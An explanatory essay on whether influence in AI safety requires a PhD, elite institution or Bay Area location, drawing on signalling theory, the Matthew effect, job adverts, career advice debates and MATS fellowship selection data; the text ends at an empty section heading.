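# Credentials and Gatekeeping in AI Safety: Does Influence Require a PhD, an Elite Institution or Living in the Bay Area?

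## What it would mean for influence to require credentials

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. Technical researchers work on alignment (getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values) and on ways of testing and monitoring models. Others work on governance, which means laws, standards and the rules AI companies set for themselves. The field is still small. Organisations devoted to it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, though that count misses many academics who do similar work under another name.

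Newcomers often believe that they need a doctorate, the backing of a famous university or laboratory, and a home near San Francisco before anyone will listen to them. A credential is a publicly recognised mark of competence, such as a degree or a post at a well-known institution. Living near San Francisco is not a credential, but it may have some of the same effect by bringing a person into contact with gatekeepers, the people and organisations that decide who gets jobs and grants and who is admitted to venues and discussions. The belief fits poorly with how the field began.

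### A field that started outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, left school in eighth grade because of ill health and did not attend high school or college. In 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By MIRI's account, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had come to think that aligning such a system with human values would be a serious problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to it. MIRI now wants AI development to stop until someone solves that problem.

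Yudkowsky reached people mainly by writing online, on the forum LessWrong and in a very long Harry Potter fan fiction. Many prominent researchers say those writings led them to join the field, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical account in Transformer, which covers AI.

Professors took up the subject a little later. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips until nothing else is left. By 2009, an undergraduate AI textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed the proposals of Yudkowsky, who had no schooling past eighth grade. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. But most academics stayed away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer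 that until quite recently they dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

By then much of the work had moved out of universities. From the early 2010s, researchers who wanted more money and time for alignment than a university could give them went to DeepMind, and later to OpenAI and Anthropic. These frontier labs train the most capable AI models. According to Transformer, a frontier model in 2025 needed more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, which no computer science department has. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to work as fast as a company without its commercial aims. They depend on donations,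 very often from people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. Critics now consider the field's distance from academia a weakness.

Because of this history, nobody can license AI safety researchers the way a medical board licenses doctors. A faculty committee, a lab's hiring manager, a donor and a forum moderator each apply their own standards.

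### Four kinds of influence

Gatekeepers also control different kinds of influence. The most concrete is a research post, which an employer or selection committee grants. Many people in these posts are research contributors, who carry out projects that someone else has set. A second kind is control of the agenda, which research leads exercise by choosing the questions and directing others, and funders exercise by deciding which questions get money. A third is having other researchers read, cite and build on one's work. Editors and moderators have some say over that, but it depends mostly on thousands of separate decisions about what to read. Finally, officials, legislators and reporters may turn to someone for advice, usually without being able to judge the technical work themselves.

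A person can have one of these kinds of influence and lack the rest. Yudkowsky had readers long before any university took an interest. A contributor at a frontier lab has a job but perhaps no say over the agenda, and the job may even reduce their readership. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers before the company would release them. The credentials needed to get a job may therefore differ from those needed to gain readers, and a doctorate that does little for a software engineer at a lab could still matter a good deal to a parliamentary committee.

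### Three meanings of "require"

"Require" is also ambiguous. It can mean a formal rule, such as an employer discarding every application without a PhD. It can mean a statistical advantage, where people with the credential get in at a higher rate. Or it can mean a causal effect, where the same person, with the same abilities, would do better with the credential.

Employers can hire mostly people without PhDs and still hire PhD holders at a higher rate. Suppose 1,000 people apply for research jobs, 200 of them with PhDs. Employers hire 20 of the PhD holders and 40 of the other 800 applicants. They clearly have no formal rule requiring a PhD, and two thirds of the people they hire lack one, mostly because four in five applicants did. But they hire 10 per cent of the PhD holders and only 5 per cent of everyone else. That is a real statistical advantage for PhD holders, though it doesn't show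 that the degree itself caused the difference.

It might be doing none. Suppose employers ignore degrees completely and look only at whether an applicant has a strong record of research:

| Applicants | Number | Hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD, strong record | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| PhD, thin record | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| No PhD, strong record | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| No PhD, thin record | 640 | 16 | 2.5% |

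The totals are still 20 and 40, but among people with equally good records the degree now makes no difference. PhD holders get in twice as often because 60 per cent of them have a strong record, compared with 20 per cent of the others. This is a selection effect, which is a difference between groups that comes from who joined them rather than from what membership did to people.

If those 120 people built their records during the doctorate, with a supervisor and several paid years to do it in, then the programme caused their success through those records, unless they would have built the same records anyway. The table would look identical in both cases, so hiring rates can't show which is true.

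Applicant pools can also mislead in the opposite direction. People without a PhD who think they have no chance will not apply, and those who do apply may be unusually strong. Equal hiring rates could then hide a penalty for lacking a PhD.

Individual careers are even weaker evidence. Yudkowsky's refutes the claim that nobody without a degree can shape the field, but it doesn't show how often people without degrees do so, because nobody kept a list of the self-taught writers of 2000 who attracted no readers. His example also dates from a time when the field had hardly any jobs to compete for.

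### Signalling and training

A gatekeeper might care about a degree because it teaches people something. The economist Michael Spence also showed, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), that employers could reward a degree even if it taught nothing.

An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and may not find out until some time after hiring. The employer can see fixed attributes such as age, which Spence calls indices, and attributes the applicant can acquire, such as education, which he calls signals. A signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if the strong ones can acquire it with less money, time or misery.

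In Spence's example, weak workers are worth 1 to the employer and strong workers are worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a weak worker *y* and a strong worker *y*/2, and adds nothing to what either can do. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** of education is strong, and pays 2 to those people and 1 to the rest. Weak workers will skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**. Strong workers will get exactly *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y\** is between 1 and 2, and the employer then finds that everyone with the education is strong, which confirms the original belief.

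The bar can sit anywhere in that range. A strong worker ends up with 1.4 after paying for education if *y\** = 1.2, but only 1.05 if it is 1.9. The employer sorts people equally well either way, so the extra education a higher bar requires is wasted. If half the workers were strong and nobody could signal, everyone would earn the average, 1.5, and even the strong would be better off. Strong workers gain from signalling only when they are scarce enough. If they make up a tenth of the pool, the average wage without signalling is 1.1, which is less than the 1.4 they end up with when the bar is 1.2.

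The model also allows a requirement that conveys no information. If the two groups are again equal in size, an employer might assume that anyone with less than 0.4 of education is weak, and pay everyone else the average of 1.5. Weak workers net 1.1 by complying and strong workers 1.3, both more than the 1 they would get otherwise, so everyone complies and the employer can't tell them apart. The rule survives because nobody applies without the qualification, so the employer never sees evidence against it. Spence also saw that an employer's beliefs can drive a group out of a market altogether, leaving the employer with no experience that could correct them. If newcomers to a field assume they need a PhD, the same could happen there without any employer ever having asked for one.

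How much of this applies to a doctorate is an empirical question. Spence assumed that education was unproductive to keep the example simple, and said that real education need not be. In a later review, Spence treated measuring the effects of signalling, "if any", as a separate research task. The model also assumes that education is easier for more able people, which is a less secure assumption for a PhD. Able people may find a doctorate easier, but savings, visas and children also affect how hard it is to do one, and those have little to do with ability.

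The distinction between signal and training matters a lot to someone deciding whether to spend five years on a PhD. If the degree mainly signals ability, a quicker proof could replace it, such as published work or a fellowship (a paid, mentored research programme of a few months). If it mainly provides training, a substitute would have to teach the same things.

### The Matthew effect

Signalling describes a single decision by an employer, but a career depends on many such decisions, and each one changes the evidence available for the next. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how well-known scientists receive more recognition than unknown ones for comparable contributions. The name comes from the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given".

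Merton drew mostly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates reported that the best-known author of a joint paper got most of the credit, and that when two people made the same discovery independently, the more famous one tended to get the credit. This is testimony from a small and unusual group, but the laureates were describing an unfairness that benefited them, which makes it more believable than the same complaint from people who had lost out.

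Prestige, the standing of an author or institution rather than the quality of a particular piece of work, matters partly because readers are short of time. One study that Merton cites found that about half the research reports in core psychology journals would reach 1 per cent of psychologists or fewer. Readers based between 15 and 23 per cent of their choices of article on who had written it, so prestige helps decide which work gets read. Sometimes it also changes how the work is judged. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name, taking it for the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they found that it had merit after all. Merton cautioned that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behave like this.

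Merton thought the effect also did some good. A famous name gets a good idea noticed sooner, which helps science even though it is unfair to the junior author.

Institutions accumulate advantage in the same way. Six American universities had awarded 22 per cent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences and 69 per cent of the doctorates held by future Nobel laureates. Their graduates were therefore about eight times as likely to win the prize as graduates from anywhere else. Merton notes that these universities attracted both more research money and more of the promising students, so the difference, like the one in the invented hiring table, does not establish the cause.

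Any fixed number of places will also shut out somebody as good as those inside, even if the selectors make no mistakes. Merton calls this the problem of the forty-first chair, after the French Academy, which has forty seats and never gave one to Descartes or Molière.

### Boundary-work

Besides judging how good someone is, gatekeepers may disagree about whether that person belongs to the field at all. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) gave the name boundary-work to the way scientists publicly use selected characteristics of science to distinguish it from activities they consider non-science. Authority, jobs and money depend on where scientists draw this line.

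The clearest case in the paper is early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where George Combe promoted phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull. The city's anatomists argued that phrenology was too vague to test and that Combe had religious ambitions. The two sides also disagreed about who was fit to judge. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to produce one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already made up their minds, and told audiences to observe nature for themselves. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get the university's chair of Logic. The British Association also refused to let him form a phrenological section.

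Gieryn's point is that scientists describe science differently depending on their opponent. He does not accuse anyone of bad faith, and the anatomists were right about the skulls. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as practical and empirical when arguing against the clergy, and as theoretical and above mere usefulness when arguing against engineers. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn argues that the main contest takes place after claims leave the laboratory, in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms, where people who cannot check a claim must decide whom to believe.

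The academics who called alignment "very fringe" were drawing such a line against AI safety, but people in the field draw them too. According to Transformer, the moderators of the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, do not consider professional work on alignment enough for membership; an author must first earn the trust of existing members.

A field can exclude a person and still adopt the ideas they defend. Gieryn notes that some claims of Franz Joseph Gall, the physician who started phrenology, later became part of respectable physiological psychology, and the scientists who adopted them never had to accept Combe as a fellow scientist.

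## The PhD: what employers ask for and what the degree teaches

Anthropic tells applicants that it cares about what they can do, not where they learned to do it. According to *Shape how AI meets the world*, its careers page as of November 2026, about half of its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no machine learning experience before they joined, and "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college". The company advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé.

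Anthropic clearly has no general rule against hiring people without doctorates. Whether PhD holders have an advantage there depends on what share of applicants have PhDs, which the company doesn't give. If half the people it hires have PhDs and one applicant in five has one, PhD holders are hired at four times the rate of other applicants. If three applicants in five have one, PhD holders are hired at two thirds the rate of the others. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since far more people write software than hold doctorates.

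Anthropic also doesn't say how the half of its technical staff who arrived without machine learning experience overlaps with the half who have PhDs. Those without the experience might mostly be software engineers with no PhD, or they might mostly be physicists and mathematicians who have one. It is even possible that all of them have PhDs, in which case everyone on the technical staff arrived with either a PhD or machine learning experience. The figures also cover all technical staff, not just safety researchers, and they come from a careers page, which is written to attract applicants.

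### What the adverts ask for

Job adverts differ a good deal on degrees, even within one company. OpenAI lists a PhD or equivalent research experience among the things that might help a candidate thrive as a *Researcher, Alignment*. For *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a senior post, it calls a degree "nice to have but not required". It doesn't mention degrees for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* or for *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a job that involves checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The agent safety job has the highest minimum salary of the four, $380,000.

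Google DeepMind's published minimum qualification is a bachelor's degree in *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026), but a PhD in *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026). For all three roles, the company accepts "equivalent practical experience" instead of the degree.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, says in its job advert *Research Scientist* that it is excited by unconventional backgrounds. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, an advert for a job building models rather than making them safe, has the strangest wording. Anthropic lists a master's degree or PhD under "Qualifications", but further down says it requires a bachelor's or equivalent experience, and urges people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification.

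| Job | Degree | Other experience wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | PhD or equivalent, preferred | Strong engineering skills |
| OpenAI, senior misalignment researcher | PhD, master's or equivalent, optional | 4+ years attacking or securing AI systems, or similar |
| OpenAI, agent safety researcher | Not mentioned | Strong research or engineering work; none in safety needed |
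| OpenAI, reasoning monitorability researcher | Not mentioned | Hands-on work with large models |
| DeepMind, safety research engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent, required | 3 years in software or machine learning |
| DeepMind, loss-of-control research scientist | Bachelor's or equivalent, required | 2 years in engineering, and work in a frontier AI setting |
| DeepMind, senior staff research scientist | PhD or equivalent, required | 6 years in machine learning, and a publication |
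| FAR.AI, research scientist | PhD or several years of research, optional | New ideas about alignment; senior role in past projects |
| Anthropic, pre-training engineer | Master's or PhD listed, bachelor's or equivalent required | A record of building complex software |

None of these employers insists on a doctorate, but whoever reads the application decides what counts as "equivalent". Some years ago a critic said that DeepMind didn't hire people without PhDs as research scientists. Rohin Shah, who now heads DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), replied that this was basically true, even though the official requirement already allowed equivalent experience. DeepMind has since advertised a research scientist job with a bachelor's degree as the minimum, so it seems to have relaxed the rule, at least on paper.

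For some of these jobs, the experience would be much harder for an outsider to get than the degree, because anyone can apply to a doctoral programme but experience in a frontier AI setting requires getting into one first. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more open requirements when it advertised for its model transparency team in 2026. It asked for a record of good work and accepted blog posts as well as technical publications.

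### From researchers to engineers

Employers used to put more weight on the PhD. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, said people should get a machine learning PhD if they could, because the team was shortest of people with that training "or equivalent experience". By 2021 Anthropic was short of engineers. One of its staff explained in *AI safety needs great engineers* that researchers could once try out an idea with a short, crude program, but prototypes now needed serious engineering from the start. The first two authors on OpenAI's paper about its GPT-3 language model were both engineers.

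Shah told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the team's needs had moved further in that direction. The team has plenty of ideas, and the hard part is getting a safety measure into Gemini, DeepMind's main model, without damaging one of the hundred or so other things Gemini has to do well. So the team has a greater need for people who will do the obvious thing and see it through, and relatively less for people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. It needs more software engineering relative to machine learning research than it did two years earlier, though Shah still wants people with good research judgement.

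An engineer can prove ability without a degree. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism, reports two rough tests from hiring teams, both hard but possible to try at home. DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would interview someone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

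The same guide, most of which dates from 2023, warns that many technical safety roles will require a PhD. The 2026 adverts suggest that the largest employers, at least, no longer formally require one. Universities still require one for professors.

### Who leads research

The vast majority of research leads, however, have PhDs, according to 80,000 Hours, which treats the degree as practically the default for anyone who wants such a role. In *FAQ*, a set of answers to career questions, Shah (2021) likewise said that lead roles typically go to people with a PhD in AI or something similar, but pointed to several leads without one. Neither source gives a count.

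Employers might reserve leadership for people with the right title, or people with PhDs might be better at leading research. Some researchers have complained that DeepMind did roughly the first, by hiring people without PhDs as research engineers and then restricting what research engineers could run. Shah thought the second explanation fit DeepMind better. Two research engineers on the safety side were leading projects at the time, and Shah expected that PhD holders would have received most of the lead roles even if DeepMind had assigned them purely on ability.

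Shah had worked with the people concerned, so this is some evidence. But managers judge who is good at leading research partly by watching those who have been given research to lead. Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem by blurring the line between engineers and researchers. It says that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers a lot of engineering, that engineers have as much say over the company's direction as anyone, and that every paper it publishes has engineers among its authors, often as first author.

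### Gleave's case for the doctorate

Adam Gleave, who has a PhD and runs FAR.AI, thinks too few people entering AI safety do one. His argument applies only to research leads, who have to come up with ideas and throw out the bad ones before they take up a team's time. People learn to do this by making guesses and finding out whether they were right. It might take six months of experiments to find out that an idea was poor, when an experienced supervisor could have seen it in a meeting. A student who brings a new idea every week gets about 25 judgments, with the reasoning behind each, in the time it would take to test one idea.

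A doctorate also comes with three to five years of funding and a good deal of freedom, which Gleave thinks is enough to try at least two ambitious research agendas. Supervisors have a reason to help because a student's success improves their reputation. The pressure to publish, which most students resent, forces them to write for machine learning researchers who have never read an AI safety forum and may not think the subject is important.

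In Gleave's view, the alternatives to a PhD teach less of this. People who work alone lack a mentor, and most need at least an hour of a mentor's time every other week, which few good researchers can spare for a stranger. Research contributors at a company have experienced colleagues, but managers often set the agenda, so contributors can become very good at carrying out ideas without getting practice at choosing them.

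Gleave also thinks that doctoral training instills simple habits that safety research often lacks. One is comparing a new method with a baseline, a simpler method that anyone could have used. Another is repeating an experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements in training a model, and reporting a confidence interval, which shows how much the result might vary.

Suppose a researcher trains a model once with a new method and it scores 74 per cent on a test, while the old method, also tried once, scored 71. The three-point difference could be due to chance. If the researcher had run the old method with five different random seeds, it might have scored 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. The new method's single score would then only match the old method's best, so the researcher needs more runs before claiming an improvement.

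A good teacher could pass on these habits in a few weeks, so they are a weak reason to spend five years on a degree. In Gleave's experience, the researchers who skip the basics are those who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced mentor. This means the mentoring may be what matters, and a good manager or a fellowship could work as well as a PhD.

Gleave's advice to do a PhD doesn't apply to most jobs. Someone who wants to be a strong research contributor should join a good team as an engineer, where they will learn experimental skills faster than at a university. Communications, project management and running organisations don't require a PhD. Even someone who wants to lead research is probably better off as an engineer at a top safety nonprofit than in a low-ranked PhD programme where nobody works on safety. A doctorate also does little to teach students how to judge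 whether a result would make AI safer, so they have to learn that from people outside the department.

Some critics think Gleave is too kind to universities. They say many supervisors teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and encourage students to fight over who owns an idea, and that almost any other job would prepare students better than working for such a person. Gleave agrees that applicants should avoid these supervisors, and suggests asking their current students hard questions. But students also learn from classmates, senior colleagues and peer review, and Gleave has seen plenty of them turn out fine under a flawed supervisor, though much of their success might be due to how programs select students.

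According to 80,000 Hours, getting into a top 20 machine learning PhD programme probably takes something like a first-author paper at a workshop and a third-author paper at a major conference. So the people who start these PhDs have already shown that they can do research, and many would presumably have continued doing it elsewhere.

### The case against

The objections to a PhD come largely from people who have tried one. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, for instance, is by someone who started a doctorate on AI safety in Germany and quit. Like Gleave, it accepts that tight feedback matters most for learning, but it denies that students get it. Students may see their supervisor once a week, and since professors supervise many students on different topics, the supervisor might not know much about theirs. It can then take months or years to find out whether a project worked. In a company or nonprofit,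 people usually check in more often with a manager and have a team around them.

So the disagreement is mostly about how good a typical supervisor is compared with a typical manager, and that varies enormously. Neel Nanda, who has no PhD, leads research at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that differences between individual teams typically matter more than the difference between universities and industry. The most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy and being good at research doesn't make them patient with students. Nanda does agree with Gleave that the field needs people who can start new agendas, and that a doctorate is often a better place to learn how because "no one can really stop you".

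Students also have fewer resources. University researchers can't afford the computing power that frontier models need, and they often can't look inside the most advanced models. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former student reports regularly dropping ideas for lack of computing power. These limits are serious for some topics but minor for others. Academics can build tests of dangerous behaviour, look for ways to break a model's safeguards, or study the inner workings of small models without much money. They can also show that a new training method works on a small model, but someone with a larger budget must be persuaded to try it at full scale.

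On this account, distance from the companies also makes it harder for PhD students to choose useful problems. People inside a lab hear about safety problems as they come up, while students have to guess which ones matter and may choose whatever would make a publishable paper. They can then spend a year on something that no company ever adopts. This is less of a concern for fundamental research, which nobody expects to use straight away.

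Doctoral students also tend to be unhappy. They work alone on hard problems with little structure, and reviewers may reject a good paper for bad reasons. Gleave accepts this too, but suspects that independent researchers and the staff of some safety nonprofits are no happier.

Still, the same critic grants that a doctorate can be the best option available. Jobs at safety organisations are so competitive that a place on a middling PhD programme is often easier to get. For a foreigner with visa trouble, several years of stable employment may matter more than anything else. Another argument for taking the PhD place is that a university might otherwise give it to somebody with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation that loses one applicant will hire another who cares about it.

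### How much the delay costs

The years a PhD takes matter more in AI than in most fields, because the research might come too late. Suppose a person can either start useful research now or spend five years on a PhD and then do research that is *q* times as valuable per year. Suppose too that the research stops being useful once AI transforms the world, and that the chance of this is the same every year. Let *s* be the probability that it hasn't happened after five years.

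If it hasn't, the PhD holder faces the same prospects that the person who started at once faced five years earlier, but gets *q* times as much done. The doctorate is therefore the better choice if *qs* > 1, assuming the student did nothing useful during it. If research done during the PhD is worth a fraction *r* of the work the person would have done in a job, the condition becomes *r*(1 − *s*) + *qs* > 1.

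| Even odds that AI transforms the world within | *s* | *q* needed if doctoral research is useless | *q* needed if it is half as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.84 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 0.18 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

Nobody knows what *q* is. One commenter on Gleave's argument suggested that a factor of three was plausible, since a few researchers produce far more than the rest, but still advised people worried about AI risk against PhDs that don't contribute directly to alignment. If that factor is right, a PhD is worth it even with a 50 per cent chance that AI transforms the world within five years, but not with the same chance within two. Someone who expects a gain of only 20 or 30 per cent should hesitate even if they think AI will take much longer to transform the world.

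80,000 Hours advises people not to worry much about any of this. It argues that how well a person suits a particular PhD probably matters more than when powerful AI arrives, because the best job open to someone can be so much better than the typical one. Alex Lawsen, an adviser there, made the same argument in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. The top two rows of the table support this, since a modest gain from good fit would outweigh the delay. But 80,000 Hours was then thinking of transformative AI by the end of the 2030s, and its more recent advice differs in tone. In a 2026 episode for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi and her guest discuss the possibility that AI will automate AI research within the next few years, and how people can move into work on AI risk in months. On the bottom row of the table, fit would have to make an enormous difference to outweigh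 the delay.

Students can leave a PhD early, which limits what they lose by starting one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* makes this point to people put off by a six-year commitment, but warns that quitting may upset the supervisor and make them warier of the next applicant interested in safety. Nanda goes further, and told 80,000 Hours that people should treat a PhD as a place to learn and leave when something better turns up. Nanda recently persuaded Josh Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join the DeepMind team. The simple calculation ignores this option, so it overstates what people who are willing to leave early would give up.

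AI systems that write code and run experiments could also change the value of a doctorate. If they take over execution, the ability to choose good questions should become more valuable, and Gleave thinks a PhD teaches this. But Shah's team has been moving towards implementation, because fitting a change into a huge and fragile system is still difficult. Nanda expects AI to automate shallow coding well before it can automate work in large, complicated codebases, a skill people mostly learn in industry. So far this gives no clear reason to favour the degree, and faster automation makes the time a PhD takes a bigger drawback.

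### Careers with and without one

Several influential people in the field have no doctorate. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, neither Nanda nor Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has a graduate degree. Nanda worked independently for a time and published a paper that a leading machine learning conference selected as a spotlight, then joined DeepMind in 2022. Nanda attributes this partly to luck and doesn't recommend this route to everyone, according to 80,000 Hours.

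*How to become an AI safety researcher* gives more cases, from interviews with eleven people in or near the field. John Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist before winning a grant to work on AI safety, with a focus on abstraction. William Saunders left a machine learning PhD before writing a thesis and later joined OpenAI's alignment team. Justin Shovelain also left a PhD, joined a fellowship at the institute that became MIRI, and later co-founded the research organisation Convergence.

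The list of people with doctorates is at least as impressive. It includes Leike, Gleave, Shah and Dario Amodei, who went on to run Anthropic. Shah didn't begin the PhD with safety in mind. *Rohin Shah*, a profile from CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, records that Shah joined the centre only in the fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe AI was important. Alex Turner, one of the eleven interviewees, changed topic and supervisor partway through a PhD for the same reason. Dan Hendrycks and Ethan Perez, also interviewees, were still working on their doctorates at the time of the interviews.

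Three of the eleven had dropped out of a PhD, and almost all the rest had finished one or were doing one. The interviewer warns that the sample is not random and leaves out people who tried to enter the field and failed, so even a longer list of names wouldn't give the success rate of either route.

The exceptions also shared advantages that a newcomer may lack. Olah and Nanda both made their names in interpretability, where a person can find out within days whether an idea works by experimenting on small models. That removes much of the need for a supervisor and a large computing budget. Saunders, Shovelain and Engels had all got into PhD programmes before they left, so employers could see that a university had already selected them. 80,000 Hours notes that being the sort of person who could get a PhD helps to show fit for the work, even for jobs that don't ask for one.

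A fairer test of the degree would take everyone admitted to good programmes in a given year and compare those who enrolled with those who took a job instead. Admissions committees would have judged both groups good enough, so a later difference in who leads research would be better evidence of the doctorate's effect. Even then, the groups might differ, since people often turn down a PhD because they have a very good offer.

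## Research fellowships: how newcomers are chosen

People who want a mentor and a research record without spending five years on a PhD usually apply for a fellowship, hoping to leave with a paper and someone who will vouch for them. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), one of the best-known programmes, is a nonprofit that runs in Berkeley and London. According to its applicant page, *Summer 2026*, that summer's round was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS welcomed people of any background and didn't ask for experience in AI safety.

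*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis dated 10 May, describes in detail how the round worked. It appears on a website that isn't MATS's own, but whoever produced it evidently had access to MATS's application records. It gives a selection rate of 5.7 per cent for summer 2026, which fits MATS's public statement to applicants that it selects about 4 to 7 per cent of them. Some of its written summaries contradict its tables, and the tables are the safer guide. For example, according to one summary, applicants in the bottom three fifths by score "essentially never" reached the mentors, but in the table it describes, between 16 and 31 per cent of them did.

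### From application to offer

The general application for that round was open from mid-December to 18 January, and MATS expected it to take one or two hours. Applicants described their background and motivation and picked one or more research tracks. MATS didn't let them use a language model to write any of this unless a form allowed it. A language model did the first screening, which was lenient and removed only 212 people.

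| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or other serious attention from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The analysis gives three different figures for how many people the mentors reviewed: about 600 in its description of the process, 804 in its table of the stages, and 1,059 in its study of how applicants and mentors matched.

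The second stage cut far more people than the first. A language model scored each applicant against a set of rubrics, and for the empirical track, which three quarters of applicants chose, MATS combined the results like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × maths

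The relevance multiplier is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the research they want to join, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Final scores run from 0 to 4. The rubric for policy and governance applicants replaced technical execution with analytical communication.

Suppose the language model gave the engineer 2 for research skills, 2 for machine learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 3 for maths and 3 for soft skills. The research score is based on a master's thesis that the model classified as adjacent. Technical execution is then 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.8, and the final score is 0.50 × 2 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 2.8 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.28. This is borderline, because empirical applicants who reached the mentors averaged 2.46 and those turned down at this stage averaged 1.78.

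The formula has no term for a degree, a university or an employer, but a degree can still raise the research score. According to the MATS selection analysis's simplified account, the language model sorts an applicant's skills into familiar, applied and expert. Publications are among the evidence for expert skills, and a PhD is a common way to get them.

| The engineer's research experience | Research skills | Relevance | Score |
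|---|---|---|---|
| Master's thesis, adjacent subject | 2 | 0.85 | 2.28 |
| PhD, adjacent subject | 3 | 0.85 | 2.71 |
| PhD, distant subject | 3 | 0.60 | 2.33 |
| No PhD, a project directly on AI safety | 2 | 1.00 | 2.43 |

On these invented numbers, a PhD in an adjacent subject helps a lot, but a PhD in a distant one counts for less than a modest project on AI safety. One more point for research raises the engineer's score as much as four more points for software engineering. DeepMind's safety team may increasingly need engineers, as Shah says, but an engineer with no research to show scores badly under this formula.

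MATS chose the weights by judgement. The analysis found that the weights that would have best predicted the mentors' own choices were 57 per cent for research skills, 23 for maths, 15 for software engineering, 5 for soft skills and zero for machine learning engineering. Using these weights would have made little difference, though. When mentors ranked only one of two applicants, the original formula gives that applicant the higher score about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the best-fitting weights. Weighting all five parts equally does as well as the original formula.

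Applicants who pass the scoring stage apply to particular mentors, who may interview them or set a test and then rank those they would like to take. In the empirical track, nearly everyone in the top fifth by score reached the mentors, but mentors ranked only 28.7 per cent of them, and 0.9 per cent of the bottom fifth. An engineer's chances may also depend on which mentors they apply to. According to the analysis, mentors who work on interpretability put most weight on maths and research skills, while those who work on overseeing and controlling AI systems care more about software engineering and soft skills.

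A few people reached the mentors by other routes. MATS let through 14 applicants because they had done very well on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them. One mentor runs a separate selection process, and 23 of that mentor's trainees were also in the main round. Mentors ranked five of the nine trainees who had passed the scoring stage and eight of the 14 who had failed it, which is about the same rate. The numbers are tiny, and most of the eight probably got in through the mentor's own process. Still, the score seems to have made little difference once a mentor had seen someone's work.

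Applying can take much longer than the first form suggests. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours spent on an unsuccessful application to an earlier MATS round: four on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors, and five on two tests. Someone with a demanding job or small children may not have 22 hours to spare for a one-in-twenty chance.

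### Whom the mentors ranked

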